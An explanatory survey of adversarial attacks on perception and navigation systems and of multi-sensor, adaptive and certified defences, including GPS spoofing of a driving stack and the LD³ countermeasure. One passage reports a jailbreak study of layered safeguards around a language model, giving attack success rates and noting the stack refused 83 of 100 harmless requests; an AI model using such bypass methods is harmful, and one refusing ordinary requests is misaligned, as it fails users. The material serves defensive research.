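# Multi-Sensor and Adaptive Defences Against Adversarial Attacks

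## Sensors, attacks and the two proposals

Adversarial attacks are attempts to make a machine-learning system err by tampering with its inputs. The systems at risk include the perception software of self-driving cars, aircraft navigation, image classifiers and the filters that guard chatbots. Most defences harden a single model before release and then leave it unchanged. Researchers have proposed two other defences. One gives the system several sensors, so that an attacker has to deceive all of them consistently. The other lets the system change its behaviour in response to attack.

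Some self-driving cars detect obstacles with both a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed a shape for a traffic cone that would make a car's software fail to detect it with either sensor. The cone looks slightly worn or broken. It is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, was therefore 100%.

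A figure like this means little without the threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, what they can change and what they want. Cao and colleagues studied a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker could buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer its software. Their attacker can change the shape of one object on the road and aims to cause a crash. In a black-box attack, by contrast, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs.

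Earlier attacks on self-driving cars had affected one sensor at a time. A sticker changes an object's colour and texture, which a camera records, but barely changes its shape, which LiDAR measures. Other attacks used spoofing, or sending a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Laser pulses can spoof LiDAR, and counterfeit radio signals can spoof satellite navigation receivers (GNSS, which includes GPS). Nobody had studied whether laser spoofing could also cause errors in a car's camera software.

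Designers used this gap to argue more generally that if an attacker cannot reach every sensor at once, some rule for combining the sensors can always rely on the one that still gives true readings. Changing an object's shape defeats this argument because it alters the LiDAR points and the camera pixels together. The problem has persisted through several generations of software. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inserted an altered traffic cone into recorded street scenes and suppressed its detection by three newer systems, two of which combine camera and LiDAR.

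### How a system combines its sensors

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate or decision, and designers can do it at different points in the processing:

- Early fusion combines raw data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before any analysis.
- Feature-level fusion (also "mid-level") lets a separate network process each sensor's data and then merges the learned intermediate features.
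- Late fusion combines each sensor's finished conclusions. A typical rule pairs a box that the camera software has drawn around an object with a box from the LiDAR software if the two overlap by more than a set amount.

Papers differ in which fusion categories they use. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes only early and late fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses all three categories and finds that most recent camera-radar models merge sensor data at the feature level.

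The choice affects security because late fusion keeps a separate result from each sensor, which lets engineers see disagreements and write explicit safety rules for them. Early and feature-level fusion can use finer detail, but they combine the information before any separate results exist.

### Random faults and chosen ones

Engineers wanted several sensors long before they worried about attackers. *SARFusion* (2026) argues for adding a camera to LiDAR because bad weather, incomplete echoes or malfunction can degrade LiDAR data. Cameras, however, estimate depth poorly. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists tolerance of partial sensor failure as an advantage of late fusion.

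The case for this kind of redundancy assumes that sensors fail independently. If each of two such sensors fails once in a thousand hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. That estimate doesn't hold under attack, because the altered cone is designed to make both sensors fail at once, when a failure is most dangerous. A fusion system's record in fog or after a hardware fault is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to attack.

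Khan and colleagues found that studies demonstrating an attack on one sensor often suggest adding fusion as a remedy, without testing whether the fusion rule would catch that attack. Only 7 of their 48 studies attacked fused systems, and most of the 48 concerned a camera, a LiDAR or a radar in isolation.

### The usual research setting

Most of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from a simpler setting than the road. The attacker takes an input x, typically a photograph, whose correct label is y, and adds a small change d. The attacker picks d to make the model's error as large as possible within a size limit:

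maximise L(f(x + d; θ), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model and θ its parameters, the numbers set during training. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is, and ε is the limit on the size of the change. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. The attack can then change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people often cannot see.

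Researchers score models in this setting by robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker targets every input. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. A model is robust on an image only if no permitted d makes it misclassify that image. Nobody can try every d, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Any published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

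Static defences, which process inputs and parameters in the same way throughout their use, have made real but incomplete progress on this measure. The main one is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 such models from a public leaderboard whose entries run to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack. On clean images it reached 93.6%, about six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, prepared attacks using public models and techniques about a decade old. These attacks also misled six deployed commercial models that interpret images, with success rates from 22% to 100% in tests of misidentifying people and evading content filters.

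These results do not settle how well a system with several sensors would withstand an attack. The formula lets the attacker change each number in a single array independently. Against a camera and a LiDAR, the attacker alters one physical object, which changes the readings of both sensors. Cao and colleagues had to make the simulated effects on images and point clouds physically consistent, even accounting for the sensors' different positions on the car. A real attacker therefore has less freedom than the formula allows in this respect, but more in another, because someone who tampers with a traffic cone does not have to keep the change in each pixel value within 8 out of 255. Robust accuracy on photographs could thus overstate or understate robustness on the road.

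The formula holds θ fixed and scores each input separately, so it doesn't cover systems that change or anything an attacker or defender might carry over from one input to the next. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) gives an example of what this leaves out. A fixed classifier has an error rate of 2%, and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 50 tries on average, and then submits that same image for the remaining 9,950. The error rate rises to about 99.5%, although the attacker has not altered any pixels. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would need an error rate on ordinary images of roughly 1 in 10,000. Adversarial training does not help here, because it generally doesn't reduce errors on ordinary images.

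The threat model determines whether anyone can mount such an attack. Goodfellow compares two attackers. An intruder who tries out patterned glasses on a guarded building's face-recognition system risks arrest with every failure. Someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts can keep trying until one passes a detector. The intruder is much better off if the same face-recognition product is on sale, because they can then test the glasses at home.

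### The 2021 proposals

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for the field, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) advised against concentrating too heavily on the small-change setting. They pointed out that malicious software only has to get past the detector and need not closely resemble a harmless program. For defence, they named two "underexplored assumptions": that systems have multiple sensors, and that systems can adapt. Real systems such as autonomous vehicles carry several cameras, and researchers could look for inconsistencies between sensors to constrain an attacker. They added that existing defences are typically static, and that future ones could evolve during use to counter attackers who adapt.

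The passage is only a few sentences long and cites one work for each idea. For sensors, it cites Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018). *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* checks whether a model's results agree on overlapping patches of a single image, without a second sensor. For adaptation, it cites Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021). *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* presents Dent, a defence that adjusts an image classifier while it is in use. In 2021 the proposals were research suggestions with fairly thin support, and it helps to restate each as a claim that an experiment could refute.

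Under the sensor proposal, each added sensor is another constraint, and the attacker must satisfy all of them together. Suppose one set of physical alterations misleads the camera and another misleads the LiDAR. An attacker who needs to fool both must find an alteration in the overlap, which cannot be larger than either set and may be much smaller. If the proposal is right, an attacker with fixed means should succeed less often as sensors are added, and less often still when the sensors measure different physical properties. Several cameras may add little protection against a painted surface, since they all record colour and texture.

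The effect of an extra sensor depends on the fusion rule. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must mislead both sensors to hide a cone but only one to create a false obstacle. The reverse is true if the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle. An extra sensor can therefore make one kind of attack harder and the other easier, and a test that measures only one kind will miss the effect on the other.

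The adaptation proposal is to use a defence that changes its input, its parameters or its rules while in use, so that an attacker has no fixed target to prepare against. Wang and colleagues class defences that only add random noise as static, because the noise does not depend on the input. They argue that an adaptive defence has the advantage of the last move, because the attacker computes d against the model as it was, and the model has changed by the time it answers.

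An experiment has to check two predictions. The first is that an attack prepared against the unchanging model should fail more often once the model adapts. The second is that attacks should keep failing when the attacker knows how the model adapts and plans for it. The second prediction is much harder to meet, and testing it requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. If the adjustment follows a known rule and depends only on the current inputs, the attacker can in principle run the same rule in advance, so the adaptation only adds a step to the attacker's calculation.

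### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use "adaptive" for defences that work in quite different ways, and evidence that one kind works does not show that the others do.

Some defences adjust themselves to each input, answer, and then discard the adjustment. Dent does this for each batch of inputs. Because these defences keep no memory of past attacks, they cannot improve with experience, but an attacker cannot gradually corrupt them either.

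Other defences learn across inputs and keep what they have learned. Only these can respond to the repeated mistake in Goodfellow's example, because a system must retain something from the first failure to prevent the next thousand. But retention also exposes the system to poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data it learns from. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this and called for work to protect adaptive systems from poisoned data they encounter after release.

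A machine that can move can also act to obtain a new measurement. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) uses this idea against adversarial patches, printed regions that mislead a vision model, by letting the system move its camera and look again. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) develops the approach further. The model's parameters can stay fixed because the input changes. This form of adaptation is similar to the sensor proposal because it adds a constraint on the attack. The patch has to work from two viewpoints, much as a cone has to escape detection by both a camera and a LiDAR. However, the second look takes time, and a car approaching an obstacle may have little time left.

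## How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose five sensors measure the distance from a vehicle to the same wall. Three work properly and report 49.8, 50.1 and 50.0 metres. An attacker controls the other two, and both report 30 metres. The mean of the five readings is 41.98 metres, about eight metres too short, but the median, which is the middle reading in order of size, is 49.8 metres.

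One false sensor can move a mean by any amount. If one of the 30-metre readings became 1,030 metres, the mean would rise by 200 metres. The median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as they are the majority, because at least one honest reading is then at or below the median and at least one is at or above it. If the attacker also sets a third sensor to 30 metres, the honest readings lose their majority and the median becomes 30 metres.

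### Fusing intervals

Sensor specifications usually state a margin of error, and an algorithm that Marzullo published in 1990 uses these margins. Each of n sensors reports an interval that should contain the true value, and the designer sets f, the largest number of sensors that could be false. At least n − f sensors are then correct, so the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The algorithm returns the range from the lowest point contained in at least n − f intervals to the highest, known as the fusion interval.

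If each of the five distance sensors has a margin of half a metre, the result depends heavily on f:

- With f = 1, no point lies in four intervals, so more than one sensor must be false.
- With f = 2, the fusion interval runs from 49.6 to 50.3 metres.
- With f = 3, two intervals are enough to make a point count. The two false sensors agree with each other, and the fusion interval runs from 29.5 to 50.5 metres.

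Ivanov, Pajic and Lee give general limits on the width of the fusion interval in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*. When f is less than a third of n, the fusion interval is never wider than the interval of some correct sensor. Between a third and a half, it is never wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be false. At half or more, it can be arbitrarily wide. In a ten-sensor simulation in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022), Marzullo's algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third of the sensors were faulty.

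An attacker who reports 30 metres is easy to catch, because the system can discard any interval that does not touch the fusion interval. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, an earlier paper by Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, therefore assumes that the attacker keeps every false interval in contact with the fusion interval and tries to make the fusion interval as wide as possible. A wider interval does harm because a cautious controller raises an alarm if any point in it would be unsafe. But if fewer than half the sensors are false, the fusion interval cannot be wider than the combined width of the two widest correct intervals.

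How close the attacker gets to the worst case depends on when the compromised sensor transmits. In many vehicles the sensors share a bus, so every component receives every message, and each sensor transmits in a fixed slot. Consider three sensors with f = 1, so that a point counts if at least two intervals contain it. One honest sensor has reported 49 to 51 metres. The attacker's sensor, whose interval is three metres wide, transmits next, and a second honest sensor, whose interval is two metres wide, transmits last. Suppose the attacker sends 49 to 52. If the second honest sensor then reports 50 to 52, the fusion interval is three metres wide. If it reports 48 to 50, the fusion interval is only two metres wide, although a false report of 48 to 51 would have made it three. An attacker who transmits last sees both honest reports first and can choose the false report that makes the fusion interval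 widest.

Ivanov and colleagues also prove that corrupting the least precise sensors does not raise the worst-case width, since those sensors could have caused it while working correctly. Corrupting the most precise ones can raise it. They recommend that sensors transmit in order from most to least precise. An attacker who controls a precise sensor must then send its interval before seeing the wide ones, whose positions are especially useful to an attacker. The later paper tests this order in simulation and on an unmanned ground robot. It also uses past measurements. If the designer knows how fast the quantity can change, an earlier interval limits where the value can be now. Ivanov and colleagues show that using this history never widens the fusion interval and can narrow it considerably.

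### Systems that move

So far every sensor has measured the same quantity. A moving vehicle has several, such as position and speed, and its sensors may each measure only some of them. Control engineers write this as

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state, a list of the quantities that describe the system at time t. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, C describes what each sensor measures, and y(t) is the list of readings. The attacker adds e(t), whose entries are zero for uncompromised sensors and can take any value for the others. Known commands, such as steering, add a term that the system can subtract.

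A system is observable if a series of uncorrupted readings determines its state uniquely. A car moving at constant speed is observable with a position sensor, because two successive positions also give its speed. It is not observable with only a speedometer, because the readings are the same wherever the car started.

A system is k-sparse observable if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that a system with up to s attacked sensors can always recover its state if and only if it is 2s-sparse observable.

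Suppose two different states, x and x′, could both explain the same readings, each with its own set of at most s attacked sensors. Together the two sets contain at most 2s sensors. Every other sensor is unattacked under both explanations, so x and x′ must produce identical readings on those sensors. If the system is observable from those sensors alone, x and x′ must be the same state, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. Therefore, only one state can explain the readings.

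The proof of the other direction constructs an attack. Suppose removing some set of 2s sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different states, x and x′, produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. The 2s sensors can be split into two groups of s. In one scenario the true state is x, and the attacker makes the first group report the readings x′ would produce. In the other the true state is x′, and the attacker makes the second group report the readings x would produce. All the readings are the same in both scenarios, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however much computing power it has.

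It follows that no system can guarantee recovery once an attacker controls half its sensors, because removing twice that number leaves none. Many systems reach their limit earlier, because the limit depends on how many sensors provide information about each part of the state. For a car with three position sensors and two speedometers, the theorem guarantees recovery from only one false sensor, not the two that a simple majority rule would suggest, because removing four sensors could leave only a speedometer, which doesn't measure position. An attacker who controls two of the position sensors can shift both readings by ten metres, and the speedometers would not reveal the shift.

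*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to attackers who also tamper with actuators, the components that carry out commands. The condition again doubles the number of attacked components. If s sensors and r actuators are attacked, the sensors left after removing any 2s must determine the state even when any 2r actuator inputs are unknown. The limit of one half applies only to sensors. In some systems, the sensor readings are still enough to determine the true state when the attacker controls every actuator.

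### Noticing an attack and correcting it

Detecting that something is wrong takes less redundancy than working out the true state. To go unnoticed, an attacker must make all the readings match another state the system could be in, which means altering every sensor whose reading would differ between the two states. If the system stays observable after any q sensors are removed, any two states give different readings on more than q sensors, so an attacker who controls only q sensors cannot alter enough of them to avoid detection.

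Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, call this property q-redundant observability and prove that a system can correct q false sensors exactly when it can detect 2q. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation*, obtain corresponding conditions for a class of nonlinear systems, whose motion no fixed matrix A can describe. The condition for detecting q attacked sensors is q-redundant observability, and the condition for estimating the state despite them is 2q-redundant observability.

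Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* that the same relation holds for error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, a receiver who gets 110 knows that an error has occurred, whether one bit flipped or two. Taking the majority recovers the right bit only if one flipped.

Two sensors that each measure the whole state are therefore enough to reveal that one is false, but not which one. With three, the system can outvote a single false sensor. With five, as in the distance example, it can correct for two false sensors and detect the presence of up to four, since the one accurate sensor would still disagree with the others.

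A car that can correct a sensor error can keep driving, but one that can only detect the error has to fall back on something else, such as slowing down, which may itself be dangerous on a fast road. An attacker who wants to stop such a car only needs to make its sensors disagree.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume a limit on the number of attacked sensors. Ivanov and colleagues note that designers usually cannot tell in advance which sensors an attacker might reach, and they suggest setting the limit, f, just below half of the n sensors. That choice is safe only if the attacker controls a minority of them. The theory also usually assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed, although the attacker may start and stop attacking each one at will. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider a fixed set realistic when an attacker needs much longer to reach a new sensor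 than the system needs to react.

The second requirement is an accurate model. If A or C is wrong, readings from uncompromised sensors may fit no possible state, and the system will report an attack that never happened. Loosening the checks to avoid false alarms lets an attacker falsify readings by larger amounts without being detected. The theorems apply far more directly to navigation than to object detection, because a car's speed and position follow simple equations, while no comparable matrix C turns a street scene into the pixels of a camera image.

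Noise can also hide a false sensor. In a noise-free system with three sensors and one attacker, two sensors agree exactly, so the third, which differs, must be the false one. With noise, all three always disagree slightly. Mishra and colleagues therefore look for a pair whose readings, over a long enough period, are consistent with the estimate that a Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking a state through noisy readings) derives from that pair. They also point out that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because an attacker can make the captured sensors report zero and leave the system with only the others. Their method matches the accuracy of the worst set of sensors that could be left, which is the best possible guarantee, but it needs time to collect the readings.

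Lee and colleagues prove that when noise has a known maximum, any attack too small to trigger their alarm can shift the estimate by at most a fixed multiple of that maximum. The multiple depends on the system and is large when some subset of sensors barely determines the state. Even a small undetected error is serious in some tasks, such as keeping to a narrow lane, though it is harmless in others.

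A designer who does not know the maximum can compare sensors with one another. The scheme in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) needs only that q, the number of attacked sensors, is less than half of the total N. It takes every group of N − q sensors and measures how far the readings stray from the group's average. In the distance example, the three readings from the unattacked sensors all lie within 0.17 metres of their average, while every other group of three contains a reading more than 13 metres from the group's average.

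Searching through groups of sensors can be slow because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Lee and colleagues reduce the work by testing only groups of a chosen size. With 20 sensors of which two may be false, their method examines 190 candidates, compared with roughly a million in a search of all combinations. On a car with a handful of sensors, the search takes little computation.

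### When defences share a weakness

The theorems' most fragile assumption concerns s, the number of sensors an attacker corrupts by any means. If one sticker misleads five identical cameras, s is five, and adding a sixth such camera would raise both s and the total number of sensors, n.

Take two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks. Independent failures would coincide on only 1% of attacks. If the second detector misses 80% of the attacks that get past the first, both fail on 8%. The second detector still helps a little, because it reduces the misses from 10% to 8%, but a designer who multiplied the two rates would underestimate the risk eightfold. In general, the joint rate for detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂ is

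p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. In this example ρ is about 0.78.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured shared failure among the safeguards around a language model. They placed seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, including a filter for improbable wording, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two probes that read the model's internal activations, and an aggregator that takes a vote over slightly altered copies of the request. The attacker knew each defence and searched for wordings that would draw harmful answers to 100 forbidden requests.

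Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone cut this to 3% and the aggregator alone to 65%, while the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. All seven together cut it to 2%, which the experiment could not distinguish from the guard model's 3%. A second attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time.

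The six safeguards other than the guard model show more clearly how defences combine. If they failed independently, their combined breach rate would be the product of their separate rates, about 14%. That figure is unrealistic because all six protect the same model and each rate already includes the model's own refusals. A better prediction is the share of requests on which every safeguard failed when attacked alone, which was 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded, compared with 65% for the best single safeguard. Combining the safeguards therefore lowered the breach rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points predicted from the separate tests.

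Most pairs of safeguards failed on much the same requests, but so did two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model. The difficulty of getting the model to answer each request accounted for 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards. Much of the overlap in their failures therefore came from the model behind them, and similar designs in particular pairs did not seem to explain it.

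The seven-part stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no single safeguard refused when tested alone. Vicuna-7B is an old and weakly protected model, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. On Llama 2, a more resistant model of the same period, the six-part stack again did worse than predicted, with 6.3% of attacks succeeding instead of 1.3%.

The seven safeguards differ from separate sensors because they all examine the same text, and the attacker writes every word of it. By contrast, someone who spoofs a LiDAR leaves the camera's view untouched. The study measures how shared failure affects a stack of defences, but it provides no direct evidence of how often a camera and a LiDAR fail together.

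### Guarantees for learned fusion

Object detection relies on neural networks instead of known equations, so it needs a different kind of guarantee. Randomised smoothing provides one without analysing the network's interior. The system makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. A small attack changes the collection of random copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the winning answer's lead is too large for that shift to overturn, no attack within the stated limit can change the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

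To cover several sensors at once, *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) limits the attacker to altering a set number of elements in each input, such as r₁ video frames and r₂ audio frames. It takes a vote across many random copies of the inputs, each keeping only a few elements of each kind, so many copies contain nothing the attacker has altered. If a fraction u of the copies is free of altered elements, the attack can take at most 1 − u of the votes from the winner and give at most 1 − u to the runner-up, so the winner is safe with a lead of 2(1 − u).

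One test of MMCert involved recognising emotions from clips with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each random copy of a clip kept 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker alters eight frames of each kind, about 61% of copies contain no altered frames, and the winning emotion needs a lead of roughly 78 percentage points to be guaranteed. Under this attack, MMCert guaranteed correct answers on more than 40% of test clips, while an older smoothing method that pooled both inputs into one list guaranteed none. At ten frames of each kind, the required lead rises to about 93 points. This was too large to establish with the required confidence from 100 random copies per clip, so MMCert's certified accuracy was zero.

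Treating the inputs separately lets the designer keep fewer elements from the sensor that is easier to attack, but it leaves the network with very little data. In a second test, on finding the road surface, each copy kept 9,000 of the 465,750 pixels in a colour image and 1,000 of the same number in a depth image. Wang and colleagues had to train the networks on such thinned-out inputs, and each answer required 100 runs of the network. The guarantee also covers changes to at most eight frames of a video, so it does not cover an altered object that stays in view and changes every frame.

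*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers changes to a whole scene, in which the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. Either change affects the camera image and the LiDAR points together. The method adds random noise to both inputs, in amounts chosen separately for each sensor, and takes the median of the network's outputs. The median is suitable because the outputs are numbers, such as the detector's confidence and the position of the box it draws around the car. To cover every angle, COMMIT divides the range into steps of a tenth of a degree and bounds what can happen between them.

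The researchers tested four detectors on 62 simulated scenes for each kind of change. The table shows the share of scenes in which COMMIT could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the detector would report the car or draw a sufficiently accurate box.

| Detector | Sensors | Car reported, turns up to 30° | Box accurate, turns up to 30° | Car reported, 10–15 m | Box accurate, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
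| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CLOCs, which fuses both sensors, is the only detector with a guarantee in every column. But the camera-only detector beat CLOCs at reporting a turned car, and FocalsConv, which also uses both sensors, had no guarantee at all when the distance varied. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv depends heavily on image features. The way a system combined its sensors mattered at least as much here as the number of sensors.

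Smoothing can also make a detector worse. Under turns of up to 20 degrees, the ordinary version of CLOCs reported the car in every scene, while the smoothed version reported it in only half. At 30 degrees, the ordinary version reported it in 3% of scenes and the smoothed version in 50%. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Certifying one scene against rotation took 600,000 noisy samples. Most of that work happens before release, but the smoothed detector still has to process many noisy copies of each scene while the car is driving. The guarantee covers a normal car that turns or changes its distance, but not an object whose shape or surface an attacker has redesigned.

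## Navigation when satellite signals are false

Few self-driving cars find their position by a vote among their sensors, although the theory of false sensors suits navigation well. Most combine the readings with a Kalman filter, which weights each one by its stated precision and copes well with random errors. Evidence on how fused navigation copes with counterfeit satellite signals comes from attacks on recorded drives and several years of interference with airliners.

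### How a Kalman filter weighs its sources

A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's position, along with a variance, P, that measures the estimate's uncertainty. (A full filter also tracks speed and orientation, which makes P a matrix.) The filter alternates between two steps.

In the prediction step, the filter moves the estimate forward using inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. These need no outside signal, but their small errors accumulate, so P grows. In the update step, the filter receives a position from the satellite receiver or from the LiDAR software, which locates the car by matching laser scans to a stored map. Call this reading z and its variance R. The filter moves its estimate x part of the way towards z:

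new x = x + K(z − x), with K = P / (P + R)

Engineers call the fraction K the gain. It is close to 1 when the filter's estimate is much less certain than the sensor's reading, and close to 0 when the estimate is much more certain. After the update, P shrinks to (1 − K)P because the reading has added information.

Most filters also discard readings that lie too far from the estimate. The usual check is the chi-squared test, which rejects a reading if

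(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.841

If errors follow a bell curve and both variances are correct, a genuine reading fails this test 5% of the time. A lower threshold would reject more false readings but also more genuine ones.

Suppose an attacker shifts the satellite position 0.3 metres to one side, and R is 0.01 square metres, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 centimetres. The result depends on how sure the filter already is:

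| | Unsure filter | Confident filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance P | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Gain K | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Test value for a 0.3 m offset | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Outcome | Accepted, estimate moves 0.24 m | Rejected |
| Largest offset that passes the test | 0.44 m | 0.22 m |
| Shift caused by that offset | 0.35 m | 0.04 m |

Uncertainty helps the attacker twice, since an unsure filter accepts larger offsets and then moves by a larger share of them.

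Accepting a false reading can also make the filter reject true ones. After the largest offset that passes, the unsure filter is wrong by 35 centimetres, yet its variance has fallen from 0.04 to 0.008. If an accurate LiDAR position, also with R = 0.01, arrives before the next prediction has added much uncertainty, its test value is 6.8 and the filter discards it as an outlier.

### Taking over a car's position estimate

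*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in production software, the filter in Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that was already in use in a taxi service. The filter combines GPS, LiDAR and inertial sensors, and its published error was about 5 centimetres. Only GPS and LiDAR measure position directly in Apollo, and two sources are too few to outvote a false one. Researchers had generally believed that such fusion would defeat GPS spoofing in practice, because GPS alone could not dictate the result.

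In the threat model, an attacker follows the car, tracks its position closely and controls the position that its GPS receiver reports. The attacker aims to create a sideways error in the car's position estimate. The car then steers to correct a deviation that does not exist, so if the estimate drifts to the right, the car moves to the left. On a local road, moving about 0.9 metres sideways takes the car off the pavement, and 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane. Apollo's obstacle detection offers no protection, because the system relies on the position estimate alone to work out where it is in the lane.

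The researchers first searched for the most damaging false GPS positions in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recorded drive. In 71% of cases, even these moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres. Five LiDAR positions arrive for every GPS position, and they usually corrected the estimate before an error could build up. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 8 centimetres.

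In 14% of the stretches, however, the error passed two metres and grew exponentially. The false positions had shifted the estimate so far that the filter began to reject the LiDAR as an outlier, so GPS alone controlled the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over. It tended to happen when ordinary noise and inaccuracy made both the filter and the LiDAR software unusually uncertain, even though fusion is meant to compensate for such lapses in single sensors.

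An attacker cannot directly see or cause these lapses. In the researchers' attack, FusionRipper, the attacker therefore starts with a small constant offset and waits for the car to drift visibly from the centre of its lane. At that point the filter's uncertainty has probably grown, and the attacker quickly increases the offset.

On six recorded drives, attacks of up to two minutes succeeded from at least 97% of starting points when the goal was to make the vehicle leave the road, and from at least 91.3% when the goal was to move it into the oncoming lane. Random false positions, tried on one drive, succeeded 3.7% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. The first two success rates use the settings that worked best on each drive, which a real attacker would not know in advance. When the researchers chose settings on four drives and tested them on a fifth, average success fell to 84.2% for leaving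 the road and 80.7% for reaching the oncoming lane.

In this study, the researchers inserted false GPS positions into recorded drives and counted an attack as successful when the filter's error grew large enough. For five of the six drives, they lacked the map that the LiDAR software needs, so they supplied the true position instead, which made the attack harder. They also ran the full Apollo software in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. They transmitted no counterfeit signals and put no real cars at risk. Apollo's was the only production-grade filter that outsiders could test, so the results do not show whether other companies' cars had the same weakness.

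### Checking the position against the lane

A camera can measure how far a car is from the lane markings without any satellite signal. The FusionRipper study proposed this as a safeguard, and *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents an implementation called LD³. It uses a map to convert the fused position into a distance from the lane centre, and compares this with the camera's measurement. It ignores disagreements of up to 0.6 metres, adds up any excess over time and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1 metres.

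In a test on four recorded drives, LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms in normal driving. The researchers also tried a defence developed for drones and small robots, which predicts the vehicle's motion from its control commands and compares the prediction with GPS. It did little better than chance. On one winding route, the predicted position was off by more than a metre within a second, which is a larger error than an attacker needs to push a car out of a narrow lane.

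When the alarm sounds, the camera and the fused estimate give different positions, and an attacker could have corrupted either. LD³ therefore relies fully on neither and stops the car in its lane. While the car brakes, LD³ steers it using a blend of the two positions, with less weight on whichever is further from the lane centre. An attacker can increase the false position's influence only by moving it closer to the lane centre.

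The blending was essential. In a simpler version, the car braked when it detected an attack but kept steering by the corrupted position. On one highway drive, more than 75% of attacks still reached their target deviation even though the system had detected them. With the full response, four highway attacks temporarily pushed the car over a lane line, but it always stopped inside the lane.

The researchers repeated the test on a full-size experimental chassis in a car park, at up to 4 metres per second. LD³ stopped the chassis within about 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Without the defence, it drifted more than two metres before someone pressed the emergency stop. Here too, software added the false offsets, and the lane position came from a map instead of a camera.

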